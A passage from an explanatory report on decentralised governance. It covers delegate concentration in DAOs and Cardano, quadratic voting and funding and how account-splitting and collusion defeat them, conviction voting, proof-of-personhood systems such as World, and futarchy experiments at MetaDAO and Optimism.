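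Growth doesn't seem to reduce the concentration of voting power either. DAOs with more valuable tokens had more delegates and token holders, but Madhwal and colleagues found no clear sign that votes were more evenly spread among them. The comparison covered only 28 DAOs, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Voting power is less concentrated in some famous DAOs than in the median one. Messias and Ide found that, in data up to June 2025, it took 16 delegates to reach half the delegated votes at Uniswap and 13 at Compound, but only one at ENS. ENS was the only DAO in Pahari and colleagues' study whose own treasury tokens had been registered to vote, which may partly explain why its votes were so concentrated.

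Messias and Ide partly blame web design for the concentration of voting power. Tally let users sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random. Because people tend to pick from the top of a list, they argue, large delegates attracted even more votes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with an experiment. They also used language models to infer token holders' interests from forum posts, and concluded that many holders delegate to people who don't share their priorities. The evidence for this is thin, because they could reliably match only 445 of the 86,445 addresses on Tally to forum accounts, and people who post on governance forums are unlikely to be typical token holders.

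The website Tally announced in 2026 that it was closing because it could "no longer build a viable business" from DAO governance, although more than a million people had used it. It has continued since 17 June under the name Cactus. If the site had shut down, the voting contracts would still have worked, but mainly for people who know how to use a smart contract without a website.

### Two large delegates leave Cardano

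Cardano, a proof-of-stake blockchain whose currency is ada, holds formal votes on matters that Bitcoin leaves to rough consensus, and on spending from a treasury of 1.42 billion ada. Ada holders can assign their votes to delegates known as DReps. Treasury payments need the support of delegates with 67 per cent of the voting power.

One of the largest delegates, Yoroi, took its name from a popular wallet for storing ada. The wallet was made by EMURGO, a company that helped to found Cardano. EMURGO (2025) explained that users could delegate to anyone or to nobody, but the wallet also offered them its own delegate. According to EMURGO's *Yoroi Wallet Is Evolving Into SecondFi* (2026), the company kept the Yoroi name for that delegate when it renamed the wallet in April. EMURGO was also a separate delegate under its own name.

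In June, attackers exploited a flaw in the renamed wallet and took about 16 million ada, worth $2.4 million, from 374 users. EMURGO then left a group of organisations that coordinates work on Cardano (The Block's *Cardano founding entity EMURGO steps down from Pentad governance role*, 2026). It later said that the wallet would never resume normal service (The Defiant's *EMURGO Says Hacked Cardano Wallet SecondFi Won't Reopen*). In October, EMURGO asked everyone who had delegated to EMURGO or Yoroi to choose someone else, because both would deregister on 30 November.

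DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November* reports that EMURGO's voting power then fell from 301 million ada to 211 million by mid-November. Yoroi's fell by only 16 million, to 390 million, leaving it the second-largest delegate on Cardano. Together they held 601 million ada, about 11 per cent of everything delegated to DReps, two weeks before they were due to leave. Most of EMURGO's loss came within a few days, so a handful of large holders may have caused it. Another delegate, Phil UPLC, gained 150 million ada over the same weeks, though the published totals don't show where those votes came from.

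Both delegates promised to abstain on most spending until they left, because they said they shouldn't commit the treasury to projects that would outlast their term. Both then voted to grant 9.6 million ada to build a system for managing police evidence. They called the project strategically important, and neither mentioned in its explanation that it was about to leave.

Votes left with a retired delegate don't count, which gives everyone else's votes more weight. Voting power is already concentrated. Across the last 12 decisions covered by DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics*, a median of six delegates cast half the votes.

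The votes cast on Cardano represent about 10 per cent of the ada in circulation. Only 14.7 per cent is delegated to representatives called DReps, and DReps with a median of 70 per cent of that voting power took part in those decisions. That turnout is much higher than in the DAOs on Tally, but it leaves out holders who have no delegate. The six largest voters account for about 5 per cent of circulating ada. Nearly twice as much ada is assigned to a default option called "always abstain" as to DReps. Holders can't withdraw their staking rewards until they choose a delegate or a default, and many seem to have picked the option that took the least thought.

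### The case for large delegates

Defenders of concentration make three claims: large delegates know more, have more to lose, and get things done. Each is partly right.

Expertise is the best reason to delegate votes, since a few people who regularly check code and budgets will usually do it better than thousands who don't. Messias and Ide cite research on Uniswap by Bongaerts and colleagues, who found that delegates with a record of successful proposals attract more votes, but that delegates with ties to big investment firms also attract a disproportionate share. Yoroi became Cardano's second-largest delegate partly through its place in a popular wallet, which has little to do with how well it judged proposals.

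Cardano's delegates have at least shown they can refuse powerful organisations. In 2026 they denied the Cardano Foundation 7.8 million ada for a conference in Singapore, and the event was cancelled (Blockport's *Cardano cancels Singapore Summit after treasury vote*). The proposal had 64.6 per cent of their voting power, just short of the 67 it needed. But the high threshold also gives power to delegates who don't vote. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* reports that a small refund failed although 129 delegates voted for it and only five against. The supporters had 2.89 billion ada and the opponents 55 million, but the refund reached only 65.2 per cent because delegates who hadn't voted still counted in the total.

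The second claim is that people with more money at stake vote more carefully. That may justify giving large owners more votes, but many large delegates own few of the tokens they vote with. EMURGO and Yoroi voted with other people's ada, and Convex's customers have handed over their votes so that they can sell whenever they like. Even a large owner has a stake only in the token, not in how a decision affects outsiders.

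If too few holders delegate, a DAO can be unable to pass proposals, as happened in the 11 DAOs with unreachable quorums. A large delegate can prevent this but doesn't make decisions any faster, because the waiting periods are fixed. A Uniswap proposal takes 11 days however many people vote. In an emergency, a security council can act faster, and a DAO can have one without letting a single delegate dominate its ordinary votes.

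Critics within the industry go further and doubt that token voting works at all. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, quotes Ali Yahya of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote that the industry had spent ten years rediscovering "that direct democracy is a bad idea". Others call it "decentralization theater". The second description fits the evidence better, because a system in which one delegate typically has 42 per cent of the votes is not a direct democracy. In Messias and Ide's data on Compound, more accounts delegated votes to Andreessen Horowitz's own addresses than to anyone else's.

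Token holders can take votes back from a bad delegate within minutes, while citizens must wait years for an election. This protects holders who pay attention. But Yoroi still had about 96 per cent of its voting power in mid-November, even though its supporters had been publicly asked to leave by a set date.

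## Quadratic voting, conviction voting and proof of personhood

Quadratic voting loosens the link between wealth and influence by making each additional vote cost more than the last. It fails if one person can pose as several, so it depends on proof of personhood, which is any method of showing that an account belongs to a unique human. Conviction voting, which gives more weight to lasting support, needs no such proof but leaves large token holders with most of their advantage.

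### Making each extra vote cost more

In quadratic voting, *v* votes on a question cost *v*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100, so the tenth vote alone costs 19.

Suppose a community of 100 people votes on whether its chatbot may give medical advice. Sixty are mildly in favour, and the 40 who are against care four times as much. An ordinary ballot passes the proposal by 60 to 40. Under quadratic voting, if each supporter buys one vote for 1 credit and each opponent buys four for 16, the proposal fails by 160 to 60.

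Quadratic voting gives people a reason to buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care about the result. Let *a* be the chance that one more vote changes the result, and *u* the number of credits the result is worth to a voter. Another vote is then worth *au*, and its price for someone who already has *v* votes is about 2*v*. The voter stops buying when the price reaches *au*, at *v* = *au*/2. So if *a* is the same for everyone, a person who cares four times as much buys four times as many votes. If every vote had the same price, anyone who thought the first vote worth buying would keep buying until their credits ran out.

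*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), by Buterin (a co-founder of Ethereum), Hitzig and Weyl, traces quadratic voting to a 2012 proposal by Weyl. It cites a later proof by Lalley and Weyl that, in large populations, quadratic voting leads to decisions whose total value to the voters is close to the highest possible.

That result needs strong assumptions. The organisers must be able to tell people apart, and voters must pursue their own interests without coordinating. A credit must also be worth the same to every voter, which it won't be if voters buy credits and some are rich. Buterin and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that society has already distributed its basic resources fairly. Organisers can instead give everyone the same number of credits to spread over many questions. Wealth then stops mattering, but the votes show only how much a person cares about one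 question compared with the others on the ballot.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a rougher version of quadratic voting in DAOs, where a member's voting power is the square root of the number of tokens they hold. A holder with a million tokens gets 1,000 votes and a holder with a hundred gets 10. The larger holder has 10,000 times as many tokens but only 100 times as many votes.

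### Why splitting defeats the rule

A person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes. If the same person opens *k* accounts and puts 100/*k* credits in each, every account can buy √(100/*k*) votes, and together they have

*k* × √(100/*k*) = 10√*k* votes.

Splitting 100 credits evenly across four accounts gives 20 votes. Splitting them across 100 accounts gives 100 votes, one for each credit, which cancels the effect of the quadratic rule. If the software allows fractions of a vote, an attacker can get 1,000 votes by putting a hundredth of a credit in each of 10,000 accounts. The problem is worse if the organisers give every new account 100 free credits, because 100 accounts then have 1,000 votes between them.

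Under quadratic voting, or any other rule that gives a thousand tokens less than a thousand times the influence of one token, a holder gains influence by splitting the tokens across a thousand accounts. Ordinary token voting is safe from this attack because votes are proportional to tokens. A DAO that wants to favour small holders therefore has to know which accounts belong to the same person.

### The same idea for grants

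Buterin and colleagues apply the quadratic rule to public goods, which people can use without paying. A free software library used by a thousand companies, for example, will end up with too little money. Each company will stop donating once another dollar brings it less than a dollar of benefit, even if that dollar would bring the thousand companies far more in total.

Under quadratic funding, sponsors provide a matching pool, and members of the public make gifts that determine how to share it out. If the gifts to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

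*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 produce $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool, while a single gift of $100 gets nothing from the pool.

The formula corrects for the benefit that donors would otherwise ignore. If *S* is the sum of the square roots of the gifts, a small further gift from a donor who has given *c* raises the project's funding at a rate of *S*/√*c* dollars per dollar given. With a hundred gifts of $1, that is $100 per dollar. Each donor keeps giving until another dollar of funding for the project is worth √*c*/*S* dollars to them. These amounts add up to $1 across all donors, so the last dollar the project receives brings them $1 of benefit in total. Economists regard that as the right amount of funding for a public good, provided that only the donors benefit.

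Splitting does even more damage here than in voting. Someone who divides $100 among *k* accounts raises the project's funding from $100 to $100*k*.

| Accounts | Votes from 100 credits | Project funding from $100 in gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $100 |
| 4 | 20 | $400 |
| 25 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 100 | 100 | $10,000 |

If the person making the gifts also owns the project, they get the original $100 back, and everything else in the last column is profit at the sponsors' expense.

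### When real people collude

Even a perfect identity check doesn't prevent collusion. Yu and colleagues calculate what two voters can gain by colluding when each has *T* credits and cares about a different project. If each spends everything on their own favourite, each project gets √*T* votes. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2√(*T*/2) votes, which is √2 times as many. With 100 credits each, that means about 14 votes instead of 10. By the same arithmetic, nine people colluding over nine projects can triple each project's votes.

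Nobody in the ring has broken an identity rule, and their ballots look like those of people who honestly like one another's projects. In quadratic funding, the sponsors' contribution is a sum over pairs of donors, so organisers can reduce it for pairs who keep giving to the same projects. This also penalises close-knit communities whose members really agree. The funding platform Gitcoin has used variants of this rule.

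Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, used quadratic voting in the first round of a programme that rewards projects for past work. It selected the voters itself, so fake accounts weren't a concern but collusion was. It later switched to the mean of each project's votes, and then to the median. Yu and colleagues point out that these rules have weaknesses too. If the count leaves out people who gave a project nothing, opponents can lower its average by giving it a trivial amount. Five opponents doing this among 20 sincere supporters would cut the project's mean by a fifth.

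### Gitcoin's experience

Gitcoin's grant rounds are the best-known test of quadratic funding with real money. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied rounds 7 and 8, which ran for 19 and 16 days in late 2020. In the main categories, the matching funds due under the formula exceeded the sponsors' pool in less than four days, and in a few of them by the second day. The match grows with the square of the number of donors, so if a project has a hundred $1 gifts and one more person gives a dollar, the project is due another $200 from the pool.

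From then on, Gitcoin scaled down every match by the same factor so that the total fitted the budget. A project could gain only at the expense of others, and donors no longer had the full incentive the theory relies on. During round 7 the pool unexpectedly grew by 25 per cent, but donors didn't give more. Pasquini explains that the shortfall was so large that the extra money barely reduced it.

Donors also tended to spread very small gifts across many projects. That could be generosity, since a tiny gift can attract a large match, but it could also be an exchange of favours. At least two in ten gifts from project team members to other projects were reciprocated. Pasquini considers this a minimum because the data may miss some links between people and projects. The figure doesn't measure fraud, because programmers in a small field often rely on one another's software and have good reason to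 support it, and because it doesn't count people who used several accounts.

To deal with those problems, Gitcoin introduced an identity check called Passport. Ito (2024) describes in *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* how users submitted one or more social media accounts and paid a certain amount in tokens. They could also raise their identity score by locking up Gitcoin's own token, so wealth could again affect their influence. A management team ran the checks and decided which projects could take part. Ito concludes that Gitcoin gave up some decentralisation to use its quadratic rule, and that the risk of collusion remained.

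Ito reproduces the results for Ethereum infrastructure in round 18, held in 2023, which show how strongly the matching rule favours broad support. Ethscriptions raised more money than eth.limo ($3,888 against $3,105) but from fewer contributions (974 against 1,310), and it received a smaller match (4.54 ether against 7.70). The top five projects each received 10.69 ether, apparently because of a cap, although one of them, INTMAX, had raised about three times as much as another, Iron Wallet.

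Several winners were already well known to Ethereum users. They included Lighthouse, which makes node software, and L2BEAT, which monitors networks built on Ethereum. The average gift to the leading projects was only $2 to $4. Gifts that small are good evidence that many people had heard of a project and wished it well, but weaker evidence that they had examined its work.

### Conviction voting

In conviction voting, support for a proposal builds up for as long as people leave their tokens on it. There is usually no closing date. A proposal passes when its accumulated support, or conviction, crosses a threshold, which is typically higher for proposals that ask for a larger share of the treasury. If *x* is the number of tokens now backing the proposal and *y* is its conviction, then at each step

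*y*(new) = *α* × *y*(old) + *x*

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old conviction survives. Suppose the software updates once a day and *α* is 0.9. Supporters with 100 tokens have a conviction of 100 on the first day, 190 on the second and 271 on the third. The total creeps towards a ceiling of *x*/(1 − *α*), or 1,000. If they withdraw their tokens, it falls by a tenth each day, so it halves in about a week.

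*Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) gives the same growth curve in another form, tokens × (1 − *e*^(−*λt*)), where the number of tokens is the ceiling and *λ* sets the speed of growth. It also describes a stricter rule under which voters who change their minds lose all the influence they have built up.

The slow build-up is meant to stop anyone from swinging a decision at the last minute, but someone with enough tokens still can, so *Hybrid-DAOs* overstates the protection when it calls the method immune to this. With *α* at 0.9 and a threshold of 900, a newcomer with 1,000 tokens can pass a proposal on the first day. Supporters with 200 tokens need six days, those with 100 need 22, and those with 80 can never pass it.

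Because conviction is proportional to tokens, people gain no influence by splitting their tokens among accounts, and a DAO can use the method without checking anyone's identity. For the same reason, it does little to limit the influence of wealth. *Hybrid-DAOs* adds that people may stick with a choice they no longer believe in because they would lose their accumulated influence by switching. Conviction also takes time to build, which protects against brief surges of support but makes the method unsuitable for emergencies.

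### Ways to prove that someone is one person

Documents are the most familiar proof of personhood. A modern passport has a chip containing data signed by the government that issued it. The holder can show that the signature is valid without giving a name by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals only that a statement is true. But many people have no passport, some have two, and a government could issue passports to people who don't exist.

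Communities can also vouch for their own members. To join Proof of Humanity, an online register of people, applicants submit a video of themselves, pay a deposit, and get an existing member to vouch for them. Others can challenge an entry they think is false. Douceur's objection to vouching applies here, since fake members who get in can vouch for more. Video is also weaker evidence than it used to be. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call on which every other participant was a deepfake (cited in Torpey, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, 2026).

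Proof of Humanity gives each member one vote. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) found that voting power became more evenly spread over time in Proof of Humanity, but more concentrated in several DAOs with token voting, including Compound. The paper measured this spread using entropy, which rises as people join a group with equal votes, so part of Proof of Humanity's improvement may reflect growth in membership.

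Biometric systems rely on a physical feature that differs from person to person. The most prominent by far is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. Its device, the Orb, is a sphere about the size of a football. According to World, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the person's eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code and checks that the code is new. It then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone.

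The person then has a World ID. To vote with it, they would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are on the list of verified people without revealing which one they are. The proof includes a code that is the same for that person throughout one vote but different in every other vote. Organisers can therefore reject a second ballot without learning who cast it, and nobody can use the codes to follow a person from one vote to the next.

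### How far World has spread

World Foundation (2026) announced in July 2026 that more than 39 million people had joined its network and that an Orb had verified just over 18 million of them. Only the verified members count for proof of personhood. There was a similar gap in April 2025, when there were 26.1 million World IDs but only 12.35 million people had scanned their eyes, as Protos reported in *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*.

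World has grown slowly for a project that aims for a billion users. It announced its 10 millionth verified person in January 2025 (Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*). By April 2026 it had about 17.9 million sign-ups, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America (Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). All these totals come from the company. If they are right, about one person in 450 worldwide could take part in a vote that required an Orb scan.

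World has said that it hopes to "enable global democratic processes" (quoted in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*), but so far its main partners use it for other purposes. Tinder uses World to show that a real person is behind a profile, and since October 2026 Zoom's corporate customers have been able to give verified participants a badge on video calls. Torpey notes that some of the financial firms trying the Zoom badge, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's token, so their interest is only partly independent evidence of demand.

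### Privacy and paid consent

World's defenders argue that it reveals less about people than an ordinary identity check. Roberts (2026) writes in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that there is no central database of individuals and that the company cannot read the encrypted identities. Tiago Sada, the company's chief product officer, says that outsiders can inspect the code. For a vote, this is an advantage over showing the organisers a passport.

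World can detect a repeat visitor only by comparing each new iris code with all the earlier ones, so information derived from everyone's eyes has to be stored somewhere. World splits this information into pieces held by separate organisations, so that none of them can read a code alone. This protection fails if the organisations pool their pieces, and people whose iris codes leak can't change their irises.

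Regulators have objected to how much data World collected and how it obtained it. In Hong Kong, where Worldcoin scanned 8,302 people, the privacy regulator, PCPD (2024), found the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin companies to delete the biometric data they had gathered there, because they had obtained consent by offering tokens. Later that year, the Philippines ordered the company behind World to stop processing personal data in the country. The Philippine privacy commission also cited a lack of transparency, according to BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*.

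The payments bring in the people least able to refuse them. EPIC, an American privacy group, quotes a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who had heard there was money to be made at an Orb booth: "The money will help me. Right now life isn't easy." Without the payments, World would probably have far fewer users in poor countries, and a vote that relied on its register could exclude the same people token voting already leaves out.

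World also illustrates Douceur's conclusion that an open network generally needs a central authority to stop fake identities. Someone has to build the Orbs, decide where to put them and prevent a tampered one from registering people who don't exist. A company co-founded by the head of OpenAI would be an awkward choice for that job in a vote about AI, even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

### Accounts for sale

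An Orb can establish that a new account belongs to a person who hasn't registered before, but it can't stop that person from selling the account. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China, where World did not operate, were buying sign-ups from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. World replied that the sellers were passing on verified World IDs, not iris scans. That is better for the sellers' privacy, but a buyer could still use the ID to cast an extra vote. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT has since argued that the black market undermines World's whole purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

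A buyer would pay $3,000 for 100 accounts at $30 each. If each account gave $1 to the buyer's project in a quadratic funding round, the match would be $9,900, assuming the pool could cover it. The buyer would recover the cost in a single round and could reuse the accounts in the next. In a quadratic vote where everyone receives 100 credits, the same accounts could cast 1,000 votes on one question, as many as 100 honest people spending all their credits on it.

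World's main defence against stolen or sold accounts is Face Auth, which compares a live selfie with the Orb's image stored on the user's phone. Such accounts are much less useful if the original owner's face has to appear each time, but for Zoom one check lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. In Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*, Matt Moynahan, chief executive of GetReal, a competitor that sells protection against deepfakes, criticises World for checking people at a single point in time. World responds that its latest version can confirm that the same person is present throughout a session.

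A voting system could require a fresh selfie with every ballot. This would stop a buyer who had lost touch with the sellers, but not one who paid them a few dollars to take a selfie at each election. The selfie also would not show whether the voter had read the proposal or had left the choice to an AI agent.

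## Betting markets as a decision rule

In futarchy, a system proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, voters choose a goal, such as higher national income, and traders bet on which policies will achieve it. A ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has read the proposal, but people who know little about a policy have a reason not to bet on it, since they will probably lose money to people who know more. Splitting a bet among fake accounts also doesn't increase a trader's influence.

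### Hanson's proposal

In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that democracies often adopt policies that well-informed people already knew to be harmful. He thinks putting experts in charge wouldn't help for long, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most. Under his system, elected representatives would define national welfare and measure it afterwards. A proposal would become law if a betting market clearly estimated that it would raise national welfare as defined. His longer version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), works through 33 design issues.

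The proposal relies on betting markets' good record at forecasting. Hanson's examples include racetrack odds, which improve on the predictions of racing experts, and markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites a long-run study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on elections. The market beat the polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before an election. But in the 2024 American election, the platform with the most attention and the deepest trading was the least accurate. Nechepurenko also points out that a widely quoted price can affect what it predicts, for instance if donors abandon a candidate whose odds have fallen.

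Futarchy asks more of traders than an election market does. They have to price two futures, and only one of them will happen.

### From bets to a decision

The Ethereum Foundation (2014) published an early case for using betting markets to govern DAOs. The best-known DAO that does so is MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain.

A DAO first needs a measure of success. MetaDAO uses the price of its own token, but a DAO could choose another measure, such as the number of people using its software. The choice matters because traders will approve anything that raises the measure. In *Futarchy Details*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines an organisation that has attracted $100 of investment and wants to attract as much as possible. Someone offers another $1 in return for 60 per cent ownership. Total investment would rise, so traders might approve. Hanson calls this kind of redistribution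 the hardest problem he knows of with the design.

Suppose a DAO that makes decisions using its token price is considering whether to pay for a new product. Its software opens two markets in the token, one for trades that count only if the proposal passes and one for trades that count only if it fails. A trader who deposits $1,000 receives 1,000 "pass dollars" and 1,000 "fail dollars", but only one set will turn back into real money. If the token costs $1.05 in the pass market, the trader can swap the pass dollars for about 952 pass tokens. If the proposal passes, these become real tokens. If it fails, they become worthless, and the 1,000 fail dollars turn back into the original $1,000.

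According to Delphi Digital, trading at MetaDAO lasts three days, and a proposal passes if the average price in the pass market is at least 3 per cent above the average in the fail market. If the averages are $1.05 and $1.00, the software carries out the proposal and cancels the trades in the fail market. If they are $1.02 and $1.00, the proposal fails. Traders may think the proposal would help a little, but a gap that small could be noise.

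Averaging the price over three days makes a brief push on it less effective. If the pass price would otherwise stay at $1.02, someone who forced it up to $1.20 for an hour would raise the average by only a quarter of a cent. They would have to hold it there for four hours to reach the threshold.

The fail market is needed because the token's ordinary price already reflects the chance that the proposal will pass. If traders think passage is 90 per cent likely, the ordinary price will be about $1.045, and the pass price will be less than half a per cent above it. Comparing these two prices would make a valuable proposal look almost worthless because traders expect it to pass.

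### Optimism's experiment with play money

The most detailed public test of futarchy against a committee took place at Optimism in 2025. Optimism wanted to give grants to projects that would bring more money into the Superchain, a family of networks built with its software. It measured this by total value locked, the dollar value of the assets users have deposited in a project.

Under rules Optimism explained before the start, forecasters received play tokens, and those with a record in its governance received more. Forecasters who did well could win real OP, Optimism's own token. They estimated how much each project's deposits would rise if the project received 100,000 OP. They bought "UP" tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and "DOWN" tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest estimates would each get a grant. Optimism's Grants Council,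 which normally awards such grants, ranked the same projects and also chose five.

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades on 22 projects, after organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. Trading with free play tokens had brought back the problem of fake identities.

| Rank | Forecasters' choice | Predicted rise in deposits | Grants Council's choice |
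|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool | $59 million | Extra Finance |
| 2 | SuperForm | $48 million | Rocket Pool |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets | $47 million | SuperForm |
| 4 | Avantis | $44 million | Gyroscope |
| 5 | Polynomial | $41.2 million | Reservoir |

The forecasters and the Council both chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, but no project could receive two grants, so the Council's money for those two went to projects further down its list. Optimism compared each group's original top five. After 84 days, deposits in the forecasters' five had grown by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the Council's five.

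Most of that lead came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. The forecasters chose the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer on either list. The two lists differed by only three projects each, so chance could easily explain the result. Optimism concluded that futarchy had done at least as well as the Council, which is about as much as the data can support.

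The forecasts were far too high. They totalled $239 million for the five winners, but a comment on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* puts the actual gain at about $31 million. This fits Optimism's own statement that the forecasts were about $200 million too high. Rocket Pool, the forecasters' favourite, gained nothing. Forecasters seem to have confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself, which counted, with Rocket Pool's tokens deposited elsewhere, which didn't.

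Optimism partly blamed play money for the high forecasts, since forecasters lost nothing real by overestimating. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, disputes that markets need real stakes, citing an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago, though he makes his living from prediction markets. Optimism also suggested that the market's starting settings may have anchored the estimates, and that projects seeking grants had a reason to push their own forecasts up. Ordinary prediction markets don't create that incentive, because a high forecast doesn't win anyone a grant.

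Optimism's follow-up study, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tested whether the grants had caused any growth. It compared projects just above and below the cut-off, since the forecasts for fifth and sixth place were almost identical but only the fifth-placed project got a grant from the forecasters. Projects with grants appeared to grow more. After the analysts accounted for how fast each project had been growing before, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The forecasters may therefore have picked projects that were growing anyway. This was more likely because they were asked to predict how much each project would grow with a grant, not how much more it would grow than without one.

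The Council objected to the whole comparison. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, one of its representatives complained that members had to guess future deposits without knowing how projects would spend the money, adding that "we are not traders". Balancer & Beets had scored poorly because it used OP inefficiently, and its deposits had shrunk when measured in ether. Their dollar value rose mainly because of higher prices. Another Council participant, in a comment on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, admitted leaving some voting slots blank and suggested that a random choice of projects would have made a better comparison.

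Optimism's Foundation replied that the Council had been free to collect its usual detailed applications and chose not to. If so, the Council is partly to blame for its lack of information, but the experiment still didn't test the Council at its best. The objection about ether is stronger, because a rise in cryptocurrency prices can make a project look successful even if users are withdrawing their assets.

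The Uniswap Foundation next tried a real-money market, held from 7 to 11 July 2025, to decide which lending service should get a grant to attract deposits to Unichain, Uniswap's own network (Geer, 2025). Four services competed for $100,000, and Uniswap Foundation (2025) reports that the grant went to Morpho. A single decision can't show whether real money improved the choice.

### MetaDAO's record with real money

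MetaDAO has a longer record. It now also runs futarchy for other projects, which sell tokens to the public through its site. The money goes into a treasury that the markets control. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO* explains that a team can draw a fixed monthly budget of at most a sixth of its minimum fundraising goal, and needs approval in a market decision for anything larger. These projects raised $96 million between April and December 2025, according to CryptoRank's *MetaDAO Funding Has Grown 4× Since April*.

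Traders have sometimes overruled the people in charge. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* describes traders approving the destruction of some of MetaDAO's tokens against its team's wishes. They also decided to liquidate the treasury of a fund called mtnCapital. Such decisions would be hard to pass in a DAO dominated by one large delegate who opposed them.

Pine Analytics' *The Bull Case for $META*, an investors' newsletter that favours MetaDAO, finds that traders nearly always approve changes to a team's allowance and one-off costs such as security audits, but usually reject offers to buy tokens from the treasury below the market price. It also finds that if a token trades for less than its share of the treasury, someone soon proposes using the treasury to buy tokens back.

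The effect of most of these decisions on the token price is easy to work out. Selling a token for less than it's worth, for example, clearly makes the other holders poorer. The record is weaker evidence that traders can judge which product will succeed. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) similarly finds market decisions well suited to MetaDAO's aim of raising its token's value but debatable for other kinds of governance.

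People also keep some control over what reaches the markets. MetaDAO's team chooses which projects may launch on its site, and any three of six key holders can remove or cancel a proposal, according to Blockworks.

### Prices conditional on a decision

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous writer Dynomight argues that the two prices don't measure what a decision would cause. Suppose traders bet on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Firing him might reveal that the board's chair hated him and would go on to damage the company. Traders would then bid low, even if they thought a new chief executive would do a better job.

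Letting the market decide stops the chair's secret motives from affecting the decision, but Dynomight uses two coins to show that a bias can remain. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund all bets on the other. Traders should prefer A, but they will pay more for B because, if they find out in time that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers will flip A, and they will get their money back.

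Bolton Bailey turned this into a real experiment in which traders learned the truth about B a day before the market closed. They bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the final prices were right. The danger is that the market closes first. Suppose closure and the discovery are equally likely to come first, and let *q* be the chance that B always lands heads. A bet on B stands if the market closes first, or if traders learn that B always lands heads, which gives a total probability of ½ + *q*/2. It stands and pays out with probability *q*. A fair price is therefore

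*q* / (½ + *q*/2) = 2*q* / (1 + *q*)

At *q* = 0.59, B's price is about 74 cents, against 60 cents for A. Even if B had only a 45 per cent chance of heads, its price would be 62 cents, so the organisers would flip the wrong coin if the market closed early.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but thinks organisers can avoid the problem, which arises only if traders learn something new between setting prices and the decision. He therefore thinks organisers should announce clearly when they will decide. If they don't know when that will be, they can hold a market at each possible moment and include waiting as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that would otherwise pass. That would give unbiased estimates of what happens without a proposal, though he concedes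 that estimates of what happens with it could still be wrong.

These remedies would work best for routine decisions on a fixed schedule. When a market averages prices over three days, there is plenty of time for news to arrive during trading, but shortening the period makes the average easier to manipulate.

### Pushing the price in a thin market

A person who wants a proposal to pass can buy in the pass market. Hanson argues that this attracts other traders, who profit by selling to the manipulator at an inflated price. Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* recounts how Ben Hawkins of the Solana Foundation put $250,000 into MetaDAO's pass market to support his own proposal to buy $50,000 worth of tokens, but the proposal still failed. This is encouraging, but MetaDAO cancels trades in the pass market when a proposal fails, so the attempt may not have cost Hawkins much. Someone could keep trying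 until the other traders stopped paying attention.

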